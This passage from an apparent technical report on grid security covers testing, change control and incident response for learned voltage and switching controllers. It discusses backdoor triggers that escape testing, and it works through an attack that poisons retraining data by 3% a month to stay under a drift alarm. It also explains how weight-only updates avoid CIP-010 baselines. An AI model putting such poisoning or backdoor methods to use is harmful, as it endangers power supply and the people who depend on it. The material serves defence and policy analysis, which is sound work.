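A developer can also keep testing new versions until one passes. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test by luck. If a developer submits 20 different versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The owner should therefore know how many versions failed before the one being offered, and should use new scenarios for the final test.

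None of this arithmetic covers a backdoor. If the trigger appears on a fraction q of days and always causes a failure, the true failure rate in service is

(1 − q)p + q.

In the owner's tests q is zero, because the attacker chose a trigger that normal conditions don't produce, but the attacker can raise q later. Running more tests lowers the bound on p but gives no information about q. Random inputs help very little. For example, if a trigger requires each of five readings to fall within a particular hundredth of its range, a random input matches it about once in 10 billion tries. Approval therefore has to rest partly on evidence from outside the tests, such as checks on the simulator and limits that hold whatever the policy orders.

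### Why an approval expires

The failure rate from a test is an average over the conditions in that test. Suppose a policy fails on 0.01% of ordinary days but on 1% of very sunny days, when rooftop solar panels push the voltage up. If 1% of test days are very sunny, the average is about 0.02%, and the policy has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 test days without a failure. Some years later there are many more panels, and the 1% failure rate applies to 20% of days. The average is now about 0.21%, twice the bound from the test, although the policy hasn't changed.

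Approval can lapse for several reasons, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | What has changed | How the owner learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The process or its data, gradually | Only by monitoring |
| Retraining | The policy, by the owner's decision | The owner orders it |
| Vendor update | The policy or its software, by the vendor's decision | From the vendor, or perhaps not at all |
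| Plant change | The equipment, usually in one step | From the maintenance schedule |

Drift is the hardest to notice, because a controller can tolerate a good deal of it. The voltage policy assumes that each Mvar raises the voltage by 0.02. If the true figure is g, a voltage error of e becomes

e(1 − g/0.02)

after one order. When g has risen to 0.025, a voltage of 0.96 goes to 1.01 and then settles, and the monthly report looks fine. At 0.04 the voltage swings between 0.96 and 1.04 without settling, and above that the swings grow. Watching g itself would give much earlier warning than watching the voltage.

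CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds to detect drift, and choosing in advance the performance level at which the process returns to a non-AI system. It also tells owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones. If a daily drift check has a 1% false alarm rate and real drift occurs once in two years, staff will investigate about seven false alarms for each true one. They will stop investigating unless they have a quick way to tell false alarms from real drift.

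A plant change is easier to handle because someone plans it. Before a new transformer enters service, engineers can put its data into the simulator and repeat the tests. But the maintenance team may not know that the controller's approval depended on the old transformer, so the approval record should list the equipment on which the approval depends.

### Poisoned data that look like drift

Retraining is the natural response to drift, but it gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the policy. Suppose the owner estimates g from the plant's records each month and retrains the voltage policy to match. An intruder who can alter the records makes each estimate 3% lower than the one before. The owner's software raises an alarm only when the estimate moves by more than 5% in a month, so these changes don't trigger it.

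After a year the estimate has fallen to 0.02 × 0.97¹², or 0.0139, and the policy commands 44% more reactive power than it should. After 23 months it commands slightly more than twice the correct amount, and the voltage swings grow instead of dying out. Real changes on the line could produce the same series of estimates, so nobody can tell from the records alone whether the line has changed.

Two checks would expose this attack. The first is to compare each estimate with the original approved value instead of last month's, which would show a fall of 31% after a year. The owner would then know that either the line or the data had changed, but not which. To find out, an engineer can order 1 Mvar at a quiet time and measure the voltage change with a sensor that doesn't feed the records. A rise of about 0.014 means the line has really drifted, while a rise of 0.020 means the line hasn't changed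 and the records are false.

An intruder could also trigger retraining by falsifying live readings so that a sound policy appears to be getting worse. A drift alarm should therefore prompt an investigation, and retraining should wait for the result.

CISA recommends continuously updating models with new operating data to improve their precision, and also validating them in simulation before deployment. These recommendations conflict if a controller keeps learning while it runs equipment, because it has no fixed version to approve. An owner can follow both by collecting data continuously and releasing new versions rarely.

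### A procedure for changes

The following procedure would suit the voltage controller. Most of it is ordinary engineering practice, with additions because nobody can tell from the controller's file how it will behave.

1. Freeze the approved version. The policy doesn't learn in service, and the owner stores its file, settings, limits, training data and test results together.
2. Write down the reason for the change before anyone trains a new version. If the reason is drift, an independent measurement has to confirm it.
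3. Run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, and run the new one on fresh scenarios that its developers haven't seen.
4. Attack the new version with false measurements.
5. Release it in stages, beginning with shadow operation and then limited authority at one site.
6. Keep a tested way back, and decide in advance what result will trigger it.

The comparison in step 3 is a regression test, which checks for scenarios that the old version handled well and the new one handles badly. Averages can hide these. If both versions fail on three days out of 3,000, their scores are identical, but three new failures on ordinary winter evenings would matter more than three old ones in freak conditions. Engineers should examine each scenario in which the new version does worse.

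For switching policies, it also helps to measure how far the new version's actions differ from the old one's. Tjhay and colleagues built a similarity score to compare a policy's actions with and without false readings, and it would work equally well for comparing two versions. It averages the share of individual changes that two actions have in common and the share of substations they both affect. Suppose the old version moves two lines at one substation, and the new version makes the same two moves plus two more at another. The shared moves are all of the old action and half of the new one, which averages 0.75. The substations also average 0.75, so that is the overall score. Engineers can use low scores to find the decisions they need to check, though a low score isn't necessarily bad, since the new action may be better.

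Tjhay and colleagues designed their false-measurement tests for policies that have finished training, so the tests fit step 4. The owner must retrain the learned attacker for each new version of the controller.

These tests don't look for backdoors. Tjhay and colleagues assume that the policy and its reward are kept on secure computer systems and that the owner can quickly restore or retrain them. That assumption is reasonable for a study of false measurements, but in an approval process the owner has to show separately that it is true.

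Staged release limits the harm from ordinary faults. If the new version runs at ten sites for 30 days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per site per day. The bound is weaker if the sites share the same weather. Staged release offers less protection against a patient attacker, who can wait until every site has the new version before triggering a backdoor.

Rolling back to an earlier policy can be unsafe if the equipment has changed. Suppose the owner retrained the policy because a new transformer had doubled the effect of each Mvar to 0.04, and the new version then performs badly. The old version would swing the voltage on this line without ever settling. The owner must either test the old version against the present equipment or go straight to the fallback controller. The previous software may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed, so it is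 better to number the versions of the policy and the program that runs it separately, and to be able to restore one without the other.

### Can a model update slip past NERC's baseline?

In North America, CIP-010, a standard written by NERC (the North American Electric Reliability Corporation), governs changes to important grid computers. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, published by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber in September 2026, claims that a vendor's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the CIP-010 baseline, so a utility's change process may never catch it. The other examples are a vendor turning on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, and an employee connecting an approved tool to a new source of data.

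The text of the standard largely supports the claim. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft of the next version, also shows the wording it replaces. Under the present version, CIP-010-4, a utility records a baseline configuration with five items:

- the operating system or firmware;
- commercial or open-source application software, including its version;
- custom software;
- network ports that other computers can reach;
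- security patches.

The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline, but the baseline doesn't include a policy's weights. If a vendor replaces only the weights file, the program that loads it keeps its version number, and the ports and patches stay the same. If the policy runs in the vendor's cloud, nothing changes on the utility's own computers.

However, an update does change the baseline if the vendor issues a new software version along with the new weights. A utility could also decide that a trained policy is custom software and record its hash in the baseline, so that any change to the file would need authorisation. Nothing in the wording seems to prevent this, and it would take very little effort.

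A bigger weakness, which Ampyx Cyber's claim doesn't cover, is that CIP-010-4 doesn't require anyone to test whether an authorised change controls the grid well. Its purpose is to prevent unauthorised changes that could lead to "misoperation or instability". Once the change process has caught an update, the utility must check that the update hasn't harmed the security controls in two related standards, CIP-005 and CIP-007, which cover matters such as network access, malicious code, logging and passwords. A new voltage policy that orders twice the correct amount of reactive power would pass all of these checks.

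The new version drops the baseline and will instead require a utility to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of any of those security controls. NERC gives software updates as an example of a change that may do so, so the rule could cover some policy updates. But a file of weights that changes only the orders sent to equipment would seem to need no authorisation under this rule, and a utility that had put the file's hash in its baseline would have to continue doing so voluntarily. The new version keeps a requirement to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it, where the supplier provides a way to do so. A signature on the model file would be the obvious way to do this for a policy.

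The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved CIP-010-5 and ten other standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) to let utilities use virtual machines, which can move between servers and fit poorly into a fixed list. According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), CIP-007 and CIP-010 contain the most significant operational changes in the package. The effect on learned controllers seems unintended.

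FERC was more worried about the phrase "per system capability", which qualifies several of the new requirements. It lets a utility use its own alternative if a system can't do what the standard requires. NERC's example is a sealed device with few settings, which could easily describe a vendor's controller with a built-in policy. FERC has directed NERC to write criteria for this exception, to make utilities report when they use it, and to send FERC anonymised totals each year.

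Many learned controllers will fall outside CIP-010. It applies to high- and medium-impact systems, and it covers distribution companies only for certain equipment, such as automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more of load. The voltage controller on its 20 kV line would almost certainly be exempt. Low-impact systems come under CIP-003, and FERC (2026) approved a stronger version in March.

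NERC's white paper on field-testing new technology doesn't fill these gaps. It recognises that utilities have to keep the grid reliable and secure while avoiding substantial penalties for non-compliance. It encourages them to think beyond the CIP standards, but aims to avoid prescriptive answers. A utility could reasonably conclude that the legally safest place to try a learned controller is one where CIP-010 doesn't apply.

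### Which rules bind, and from when

Only some of the documents that engineers cite in this field are law.

| Document | Standing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | Binding on covered US utilities | In force now |
| CIP-010-5 | Approved, and open to early adoption | Binding from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding in the EU | From 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
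| IEC 62443 and IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | No general date |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary | No general date |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Published in December 2025 |

It is unclear exactly when CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028. But NERC's plan specifies the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026, which appears to mean 1 July 2028. Utilities may adopt the new standards early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the first could switch in November 2026.

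The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It is debatable whether the voltage controller qualifies, since its job is normal control and a separate relay protects the line. But the Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a policy that can switch transmission lines could well meet that definition.

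For systems in this category, Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As Tjhay and colleagues quote it, the article covers attacks on training data and pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. That is close to a list of the threats to a learned controller, but they point out that the Act doesn't give a method for measuring robustness or address resilience. An existing standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, defines useful properties, such as whether the output stays stable when the input changes slightly. But it was written mainly for models that classify or predict, and it has no performance measures for those properties. An owner could therefore formally satisfy Article 15 with a test as weak as adding random noise to the inputs.

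The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, its formal check before a system enters use, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are exempt, even for a system that continues to learn. This exemption gives vendors a good reason to write a retraining procedure early. It could also let slow poisoning, which works through a long series of small changes, pass without a new assessment.

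These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but were postponed to 2 December 2027 for this category, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a European owner who wants these protections has to put them in the contract.

IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, and IEC 61508 covers their functional safety. Companies and regulators rely on both, but neither is a law. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. CISA recommends that owners consider whether it applies to their equipment. CISA also says that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with office computing rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. Owners therefore have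 to combine a safety standard with an AI standard, neither of which was designed for trained policies that control machinery.

### AAIGF-E, a proposed framework for the electric sector

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) is one attempt to connect these documents. Rana, who works on AI governance and industrial security, posted it on the paper-sharing site SSRN in April 2026. The framework sets out 111 controls in 11 domains for AI in bulk electric systems and maps them to the CIP standards, IEC 62443 and several general AI risk frameworks. Rana has also submitted comments on gaps in IEC 62443's treatment of machine learning.

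The mapping is probably the most useful part. A utility that already keeps records for CIP auditors could use it to see which records also serve as evidence about its AI systems, and which controls have no counterpart in the rules it follows. In the next paper, from May 2026, Rana made this kind of comparison for NERC CIP and looked for structural gaps. Such a comparison ought to find gaps like the missing test of control behaviour in CIP-010.

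There is much less evidence that the framework works. Rana describes the May paper as a comparison of one set of controls with another. Such a comparison can reveal missing rules, but not whether a utility's staff can follow 111 controls or whether following them would stop a bad policy. Rana mentions no trial at a utility in describing either paper. A transmission operator with a compliance department might manage so many controls, but the owner of one 2 Mvar device would spend more effort on them than the controller saves.

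A fair trial wouldn't be hard to design. A utility could give its staff a retrained policy with a known flaw, such as the 3% monthly error in the voltage example. It could then check whether those using the framework find the flaw before release more often than those using the utility's existing procedure.

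## When security measures and safety functions conflict

Security measures make a learned controller harder to attack, but some also make it slower to respond, harder to repair or harder to operate in an emergency. The conflict is worse during a suspected attack, because disconnecting a device may stop an intruder but also remove a function the grid needs.

US agencies pressed owners to adopt more of these controls in 2026. In April, CISA published guidance on applying zero trust to OT with the FBI and the departments of War, Energy and State. Later in the year, NSA published an information sheet for national security and defence systems. ExecutiveGov reports that NSA advises owners to assume an intruder may already be inside the network and to keep verifying users, devices and communications, though each check takes time.

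### Delay in the control loop

Suppose the voltage controller acts every 100 milliseconds. A reading takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, the policy takes 30 to compute a command, and the command takes 20 to reach the device. That leaves 10 milliseconds. If authentication adds 4 milliseconds to each of the two messages, the cycle takes 98 milliseconds and still fits. If it adds 6, the cycle takes 102, so the policy starts its next cycle before the last command has taken effect. It then corrects the same error twice, which can make the voltage swing, as in the hardware-in-the-loop example. The owner should measure the slowest messages as well as the average ones.

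Protection relays have far less time. IEC 61850, the main standard for communication inside substations, allows about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent trip messages to pass between devices. In the microgrid test of a fallback controller, a message took 4.3 milliseconds just to travel to an off-campus computer and back, so a relay can't wait for a distant server to authorize each trip.

Encryption hides a message's content, while authentication shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it. A message that must arrive quickly may need only one of them. A trip order, for example, contains little worth hiding, but a forged one could disconnect customers, so authentication matters more.

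The authentication method also affects the delay. A digital signature requires a lot of computation for a small device. A message authentication code, which both devices calculate with a shared key, requires much less, but an intruder who steals the key from one device can forge messages from every device that uses it.

Slower control loops leave more time for security checks, though delay still has drawbacks. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated generators that had to wait for authorisation before carrying out new orders. The wait was 0.1 seconds for unrestricted orders and 0.2 seconds for restricted ones in the faster setting, and 0.4 and 0.6 seconds in the slower one. The two settings used identical orders and differed only in timing.

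With the longer wait, the average peak frequency deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz, and the settling time roughly tripled, from 0.08 to 0.23 seconds. The maximum rate of frequency change barely differed, because it depends on the initial gap between generation and demand, and a delay only makes that gap last longer. These deviations are small compared with the study's 0.5 Hz reference for serious stress. The researchers also assumed the delays, so the result shows how a grid might react to slow authorisation but not how slow authorisation would be in a real system.

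One remedy is to authorise urgent actions in advance and let a local device carry them out. Lotto and colleagues recommend that any stored permission specify what it covers, how long it lasts and what would cancel it. Otherwise an intruder could keep using a permission granted under different conditions.

### Patching equipment that can't easily stop

A patch closes a known weakness, but installing it may require a restart, and some processes can stop only during a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year, a weakness that becomes known at a random time stays open for six months on average and nearly a year at worst. A second controller shortens the wait because engineers can patch one while the other runs, though the plant has no spare during the patching.

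Testing delays patches further. A patch to the program that runs the policy may change its timing, so at least some of the approval tests have to be repeated. An owner who skips them to close a security hole quickly may introduce a fault into a working controller. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, limiting the controller's authority until the tests are finished is probably better than leaving the hole open or installing an untested patch.

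Some equipment will never get a patch. Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, as Lotto and colleagues point out, while manufacturers drop support or disappear. The owner can put a gateway in front of an old device to check its traffic, but many gateways inspect only addresses and connections, so they can't distinguish a request to read the voltage from a command to change it. Such a gateway may also miss traffic between the devices behind it, and an intruder who takes it over may reach all of them.

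Devices often prove their identity with a digital certificate that expires on a fixed date. If nobody can renew the certificate on an old sensor, a gateway that rejects expired certificates will eventually cut the sensor off, even if it still works.

Delivering a patch can also let an attacker in. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed industrial companies in 2026 about AI threats to OT. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 24% named compromised removable media as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier. This category includes the USB drives and engineering laptops that carry patches into isolated plants.

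### Access in an emergency

Suppose the voltage has reached 1.06 and is rising by 0.01 a minute, and the operator wants to switch the policy off. The control system requires a one-time code, which a server at headquarters sends to the operator's mobile phone. If the fault that is raising the voltage has also disrupted the phone network, the code doesn't arrive, and after five minutes of failed logins the voltage is 1.11.

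Switching the policy off should not require a login, because misuse only transfers control to the fallback controller. If the physical switch is in a locked and staffed control room, the door already restricts access to it.

Other emergency actions, such as raising a limit, need more protection. The owner could keep a sealed local password for an account that permits only a short list of actions, sets off an alarm when used, and expires at the end of the shift. The account must work when the link to headquarters is down, so staff should test it with the link unplugged.

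Emergency exceptions also attract attackers. According to Help Net Security, staff often approve field changes and after-hours remote access over the phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice, and voice-cloning tools now need less recorded speech to copy a voice convincingly. One in five respondents had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with deepfakes. Calling back on a known number takes about a minute and defeats most such calls. Requiring a callback is reasonable before staff open remote access, but it would be dangerous before someone can stop a machine.

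### Explanations that help an attacker

Operators are more likely to catch a bad recommendation if they know the reasons for it. CISA advises owners to maintain transparency, and the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. But anything that helps an operator understand a policy may help an attacker understand it too.

Many explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. If an attacker can only send trial readings to a voltage policy with 100 inputs, estimating its sensitivity to each input at one moment takes about 101 trials. The attacker needs one trial with the original readings and one for each input, with only that input changed slightly. A single explanation covering every input could give the attacker much the same information.

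In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) tested attacks that used model explanations against targets including intrusion detectors, a model that recognises power-quality problems, and industrial vision systems. The explanations guided the choice of false inputs, made data poisoning more efficient and made models easier to copy. Sánchez Collado also argues that legal transparency duties could spread explanations to outside auditors and system integrators, giving attackers more places to steal them from.

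None of these models controlled equipment, so the dissertation doesn't show how much an explanation would help someone attack a policy. Explanations should still help attackers, because attacks on policies also depend on knowing which inputs matter.

Hiding the explanations altogether would be a mistake. If a policy orders 2 Mvar for no obvious reason, an operator who knows that one meter drove the decision can check that meter. A reasonable compromise is to show operators the predicted effect of each order and the one or two readings behind it, and to keep the full breakdown in a separate store for engineers and auditors, with a log of who opens it. Another defence is to spread a detector's reliance across more of its inputs, which Sánchez Collado found made the detector considerably more robust with little downside.

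### Safety procedures that open a route for an intruder

Safety procedures can also weaken security. When a fault occurs, staff may connect diagnostic equipment, put a device into maintenance mode or temporarily expose a computer that is normally unreachable. An attacker may then be able to exploit a software flaw that nobody could exploit in normal operation.

*Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such cases. It combines three kinds of diagram that engineers normally keep separate: attack graphs, which show how an intruder can move from one computer to another; fault trees, which show how small failures combine into large ones; and event trees, which show the safety steps that follow a fault. The method represents every step in the same form, as the conditions that must hold before it and the facts that change after it. A planning program then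 searches for any sequence of steps that leads from an intruder's first foothold to a serious physical failure.

The method needs this common form because a safety step can change a fact that a later attack depends on. An analysis that ends when the safety response begins can't find such a sequence.

The method was tested on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers often use as a benchmark. When the model included only attacks and faults, the planner found no way to reach the most serious failure. After the prescribed safety responses were added, it found one and identified the safety step responsible. Isolating the equipment that this step exposed, or adding security controls around it, removed that route.

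This is good evidence that such routes can exist, but it comes from one simulated plant, so it can't show how common they are. The method considers only known software weaknesses, and the owner has to repeat the analysis whenever the network changes. It also relies on experts to describe attacks, faults and procedures in consistent terms, and a fact missing from that description could cause the method to miss a real route.

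The voltage controller could have the same problem. Suppose the written procedure for strange behaviour is to open the vendor's remote connection so that an engineer can inspect the policy. An intruder with a stolen vendor password can use it only while the connection is open, and so has a reason to provoke strange behaviour. The inspection is still needed because the behaviour may come from a real fault, but the owner can make the connection read-only, have someone on site watch the session, and set the connection to close automatically.

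### What disconnection takes away

On an office network, blocking a suspicious computer is usually the cautious choice. On a grid, it can cause physical harm.

Suppose the line's voltage would be 0.93 per unit on a busy evening, but the device holds it at 0.97 by supplying 2 Mvar. An alarm indicates that an intruder may have taken over the terminal unit that connects both the device and the voltage sensor to the control room. Disconnecting the unit stops any forged commands. But if the device shuts down when it loses contact, the voltage falls to 0.93, and control-room operators can't see the drop because the sensor reported through the same unit.

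The device could instead hold its last output when it loses contact, but either setting can be wrong, depending on the hour. Holding the output works until the load falls overnight. If the line's voltage would then be 1.02 per unit without the device, the 2 Mvar raises it to 1.06.

Lotto and colleagues propose a framework called safety-aware zero trust to handle conflicts between security measures and safety functions. It treats three permissions separately: whether people can see a device's data, whether the data may influence automatic decisions, and whether the device may accept commands that change the process. Ordinary network controls often grant or remove all three together.

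Suppose three sensors read 1.029, 1.030 and 0.971, and the owner suspects the third. Under this framework, the control system can leave the third reading out of its average, which becomes 1.0295, while the operator still sees 0.971 on the screen. The operator can then watch whether the third reading moves with the other two, which helps distinguish a broken sensor from a falsified reading.

A false reading can make a sound controller give a harmful order, so blocking commands alone would not contain an attack of this kind. The framework therefore includes a telemetry broker, a program that sits between the sensors and the automation and controls how much influence each reading has. The broker has five modes.

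| Mode | Data people can see | Influence on automation | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | Normal | All authorised commands |
| Guarded | Selected or all | Reduced, or subject to extra checks | Limited in size, speed or duration |
| Observation-only | Selected, for monitoring and diagnosis | None or very little | No remote commands |
| Safe-local | What reduced operation requires | Local safety functions only | Remote commands blocked or restricted, local protection still active |
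| Isolated | None, apart from protected health checks | None | None, apart from protected recovery actions |

A more restrictive mode can be less safe. On the busy evening, isolating the voltage device would be the most restrictive choice and could also be the most harmful.

### The four costs of a response

A second program, the safety engine, selects a mode for each device. It first discards any combination that breaks a fixed rule, such as one that would overload a line beyond a set limit. Among the rest, it chooses the one with the lowest value of

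λ₁ × cyber risk + λ₂ × operating cost + λ₃ × response risk + λ₄ × switching cost

where each λ is a weight that the owner sets. Cyber risk is the harm an attacker could still do with the permissions that remain. Operating cost is lost performance that causes no physical harm, such as a less accurate estimate of the grid's state. Response risk is the physical harm that the restriction itself causes, and switching cost covers the effort of changing modes and changing back.

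To calculate response risk, the engine predicts the physical harm under the proposed response and under a fixed reference, such as leaving everything as it is, and counts only the increase. Both predictions assume that the attacker does nothing more. Otherwise, the sum would count harm from the attack twice, as both cyber risk and response risk.

Here are invented scores for the voltage device, with every weight set to 1.

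| Mode | Cyber risk | Operating cost | Response risk | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Guarded | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Isolated | 0 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

The engine chooses guarded mode. If the owner raises the weight on cyber risk to 3, guarded and isolated modes tie at 12, and above 3 the engine chooses isolation. The choice depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure, so the owner should at least set the weights before an incident. If the owner has forbidden any voltage below 0.95, the engine cannot choose isolation when it would breach that limit, whatever the weights.

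### Results on a simulated 30-bus grid

Lotto and colleagues tested the framework on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard test grid, with 55 measurement streams and six generators. In the simulation, an attacker started with a few compromised measurement devices, spread to others and sent false readings designed to get past the usual residual test. A conventional optimisation program controlled the generators, so the test involved no learned controller.

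The first experiment concerned telemetry only. It compared no restrictions, a simple choice between full trust and isolation, and the graduated modes.

| Measure | No restrictions | Trust or isolate | Graduated modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of measurement devices compromised | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| False-data attacks that passed the test and kept a meaningful effect | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
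| Measurement streams still visible | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Estimation uncertainty, relative to no restrictions | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Both kinds of restriction worked far better than none. The graduated modes kept slightly more data visible than simple isolation, on average about a quarter of one stream out of 55, but slightly more attacks succeeded and the estimates were slightly less certain. On these figures, an owner who already isolates suspect sensors would gain little from the more complicated graduated modes, though one extra stream could matter a great deal if it came from the right place.

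In the second experiment, the engine also restricted commands to generators, making 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of demand. The restrictions led to outcomes that broke a fixed physical limit in 15 cases at the lowest demand, 18 at the middle level and 23 at the highest. No outcomes broke a limit when the same commands went through unrestricted. At the highest demand, every case involved too much generation and at least one generator that no longer accepted remote commands. This supports the framework's basic premise that a defensive restriction can do physical harm by itself.

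It doesn't show that the engine can avoid that harm. In the second experiment, removing the response-risk term changed none of the engine's choices. A third experiment added a prediction of how the frequency would move over the next few seconds, which changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. The grid came under less stress in 40 of those cases, more in 49 and the same in three, a split that could easily be due to chance.

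Lotto and colleagues say their results establish only that engineers can build such a system and inspect its decisions, not that it is universally safe or gives consistently better control. They also note that the model leaves out voltage effects, protection equipment, cascading failures and attackers who adapt. The test therefore did not cover the voltage controller.

The evidence for using a weighted formula to choose among the three permissions is weak so far. Separating them still looks worthwhile, since an owner can do that with much simpler rules.

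### When an alarm justifies disconnection

A simple calculation shows how sure an owner should be before disconnecting a device. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls it, A the harm the attacker would do, and D the harm from disconnecting it. If disconnection prevents the whole attack, it makes sense when

p × A > D, or p > D / A.

Suppose the attack would cause 100 units of harm. At light load, disconnecting the device causes 10 units of harm, so the owner should disconnect it when the probability of the attack, p, is above 10%. Under heavy load, when the grid depends more on the device, disconnection causes 40 units, and the threshold rises to 40%. If heavy load also made the attack four times as harmful, the threshold would return to 10%. The owner therefore has to estimate the harm from the attack and the harm from disconnection under the same conditions.

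An alarm gives less certainty than people tend to expect. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal checks, on a device that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised when the check runs. After one alarm,

p = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Almost every alarm is false, because normal checks vastly outnumber attacks. That is far below both thresholds. If the detector ran once an hour and the owner disconnected the device at every alarm, the grid would lose it about every four days for nothing.

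If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, p rises to about 50%, which is above both thresholds. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which isn't true of two programs that read the same faulty sensor.

The probability that an alarm signals an attack depends as much on context as on the detector. On a day when attackers are striking similar sites, as they did in Poland in December 2025, the starting probability might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm then raises it to 50%. An owner who receives a warning from a national response team should act on less evidence.

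Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the starting probability is the hardest to estimate. The calculation still shows which unknowns matter. Here, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise p after one alarm from about 1% to 9%, while improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change it.

### Limiting a controller before cutting it off

The owner usually has intermediate options between doing nothing and disconnecting. Suppose that limiting the voltage policy to 0.5 Mvar causes 0.5 units of harm and prevents 80 of the 100 units of harm from an attack. The table gives the expected harm from each choice.

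| Evidence | Do nothing | Limit to 0.5 Mvar | Disconnect at light load | Disconnect at heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm (p ≈ 1%) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 10 | 40 |
| Two independent alarms (p ≈ 50%) | 49.5 | 10.4 | 10 | 40 |

After one alarm, the limit is slightly better than doing nothing, and disconnection is much worse than either. After two alarms, disconnection is very slightly better than the limit at light load, but the limit is clearly best under heavy load, even though p is above the 40% threshold. That threshold is based on comparing disconnection only with doing nothing, so an owner who relies on it may disconnect a device too early when a milder response exists.

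For the voltage controller, a graduated plan might run as follows:

1. After one alarm, cap changes at 0.5 Mvar and compare the sensor with an independent one.
2. If the sensors disagree, stop the automation from using the suspect reading but keep it on the operator's screen.
3. If the evidence points to the policy or its computer, withdraw its commands and start the fallback controller.
4. Isolate the equipment completely once someone on site can read the voltage and operate the device.

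The plan needs a time limit for each step, because an intruder can use the delay. A policy limited to 0.5 Mvar per change can still push the voltage out of its band in a few changes, so the total change needs a cap too. Restoring permissions also requires evidence. Lotto and colleagues treat each restoration as a new decision, which may require fresh checks of the device and a minimum wait.

Owners can't withdraw an AI system's commands if they don't know it can send them. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%. Help Net Security explains that these systems often combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and that none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. Michael Hoffman, who wrote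 the survey report, recommends rejecting set-points outside equipment limits, capping how fast set-points can change, flagging unusual ones and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. An owner who already had these checks in place could tighten them within seconds of an alarm.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. The SANS Institute says that delays in incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty over who leads containment and who may isolate a control system. An office security team may want to disconnect at once, while control room operators want to keep supplying power. CISA tells owners to include AI systems in their incident response plans. For the voltage controller, the plan should name one person on each shift who may disconnect it and set the thresholds for light and heavy load in advance.

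### How long people can run the process by hand

The harm from disconnection also depends on how long it lasts. If running without the controller causes 2 units of harm a day and the owner can restore it in five days, the total is 10 and the threshold is 10%. If the investigation takes 20 days, the total is 40 and the threshold is 40%, even at light load. Faster recovery therefore lets an owner disconnect a suspect device on weaker evidence.

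In a widely repeated SANS survey result, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a US industry group, cites the survey, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). In November 2026, the coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

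The 15% figure comes from the survey behind the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Besides the 15% who said yes, 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know, so the survey doesn't show that the other 85% can't do it. The 40% is arguably more worrying, because an owner who doesn't know how long manual operation can last can't estimate D.

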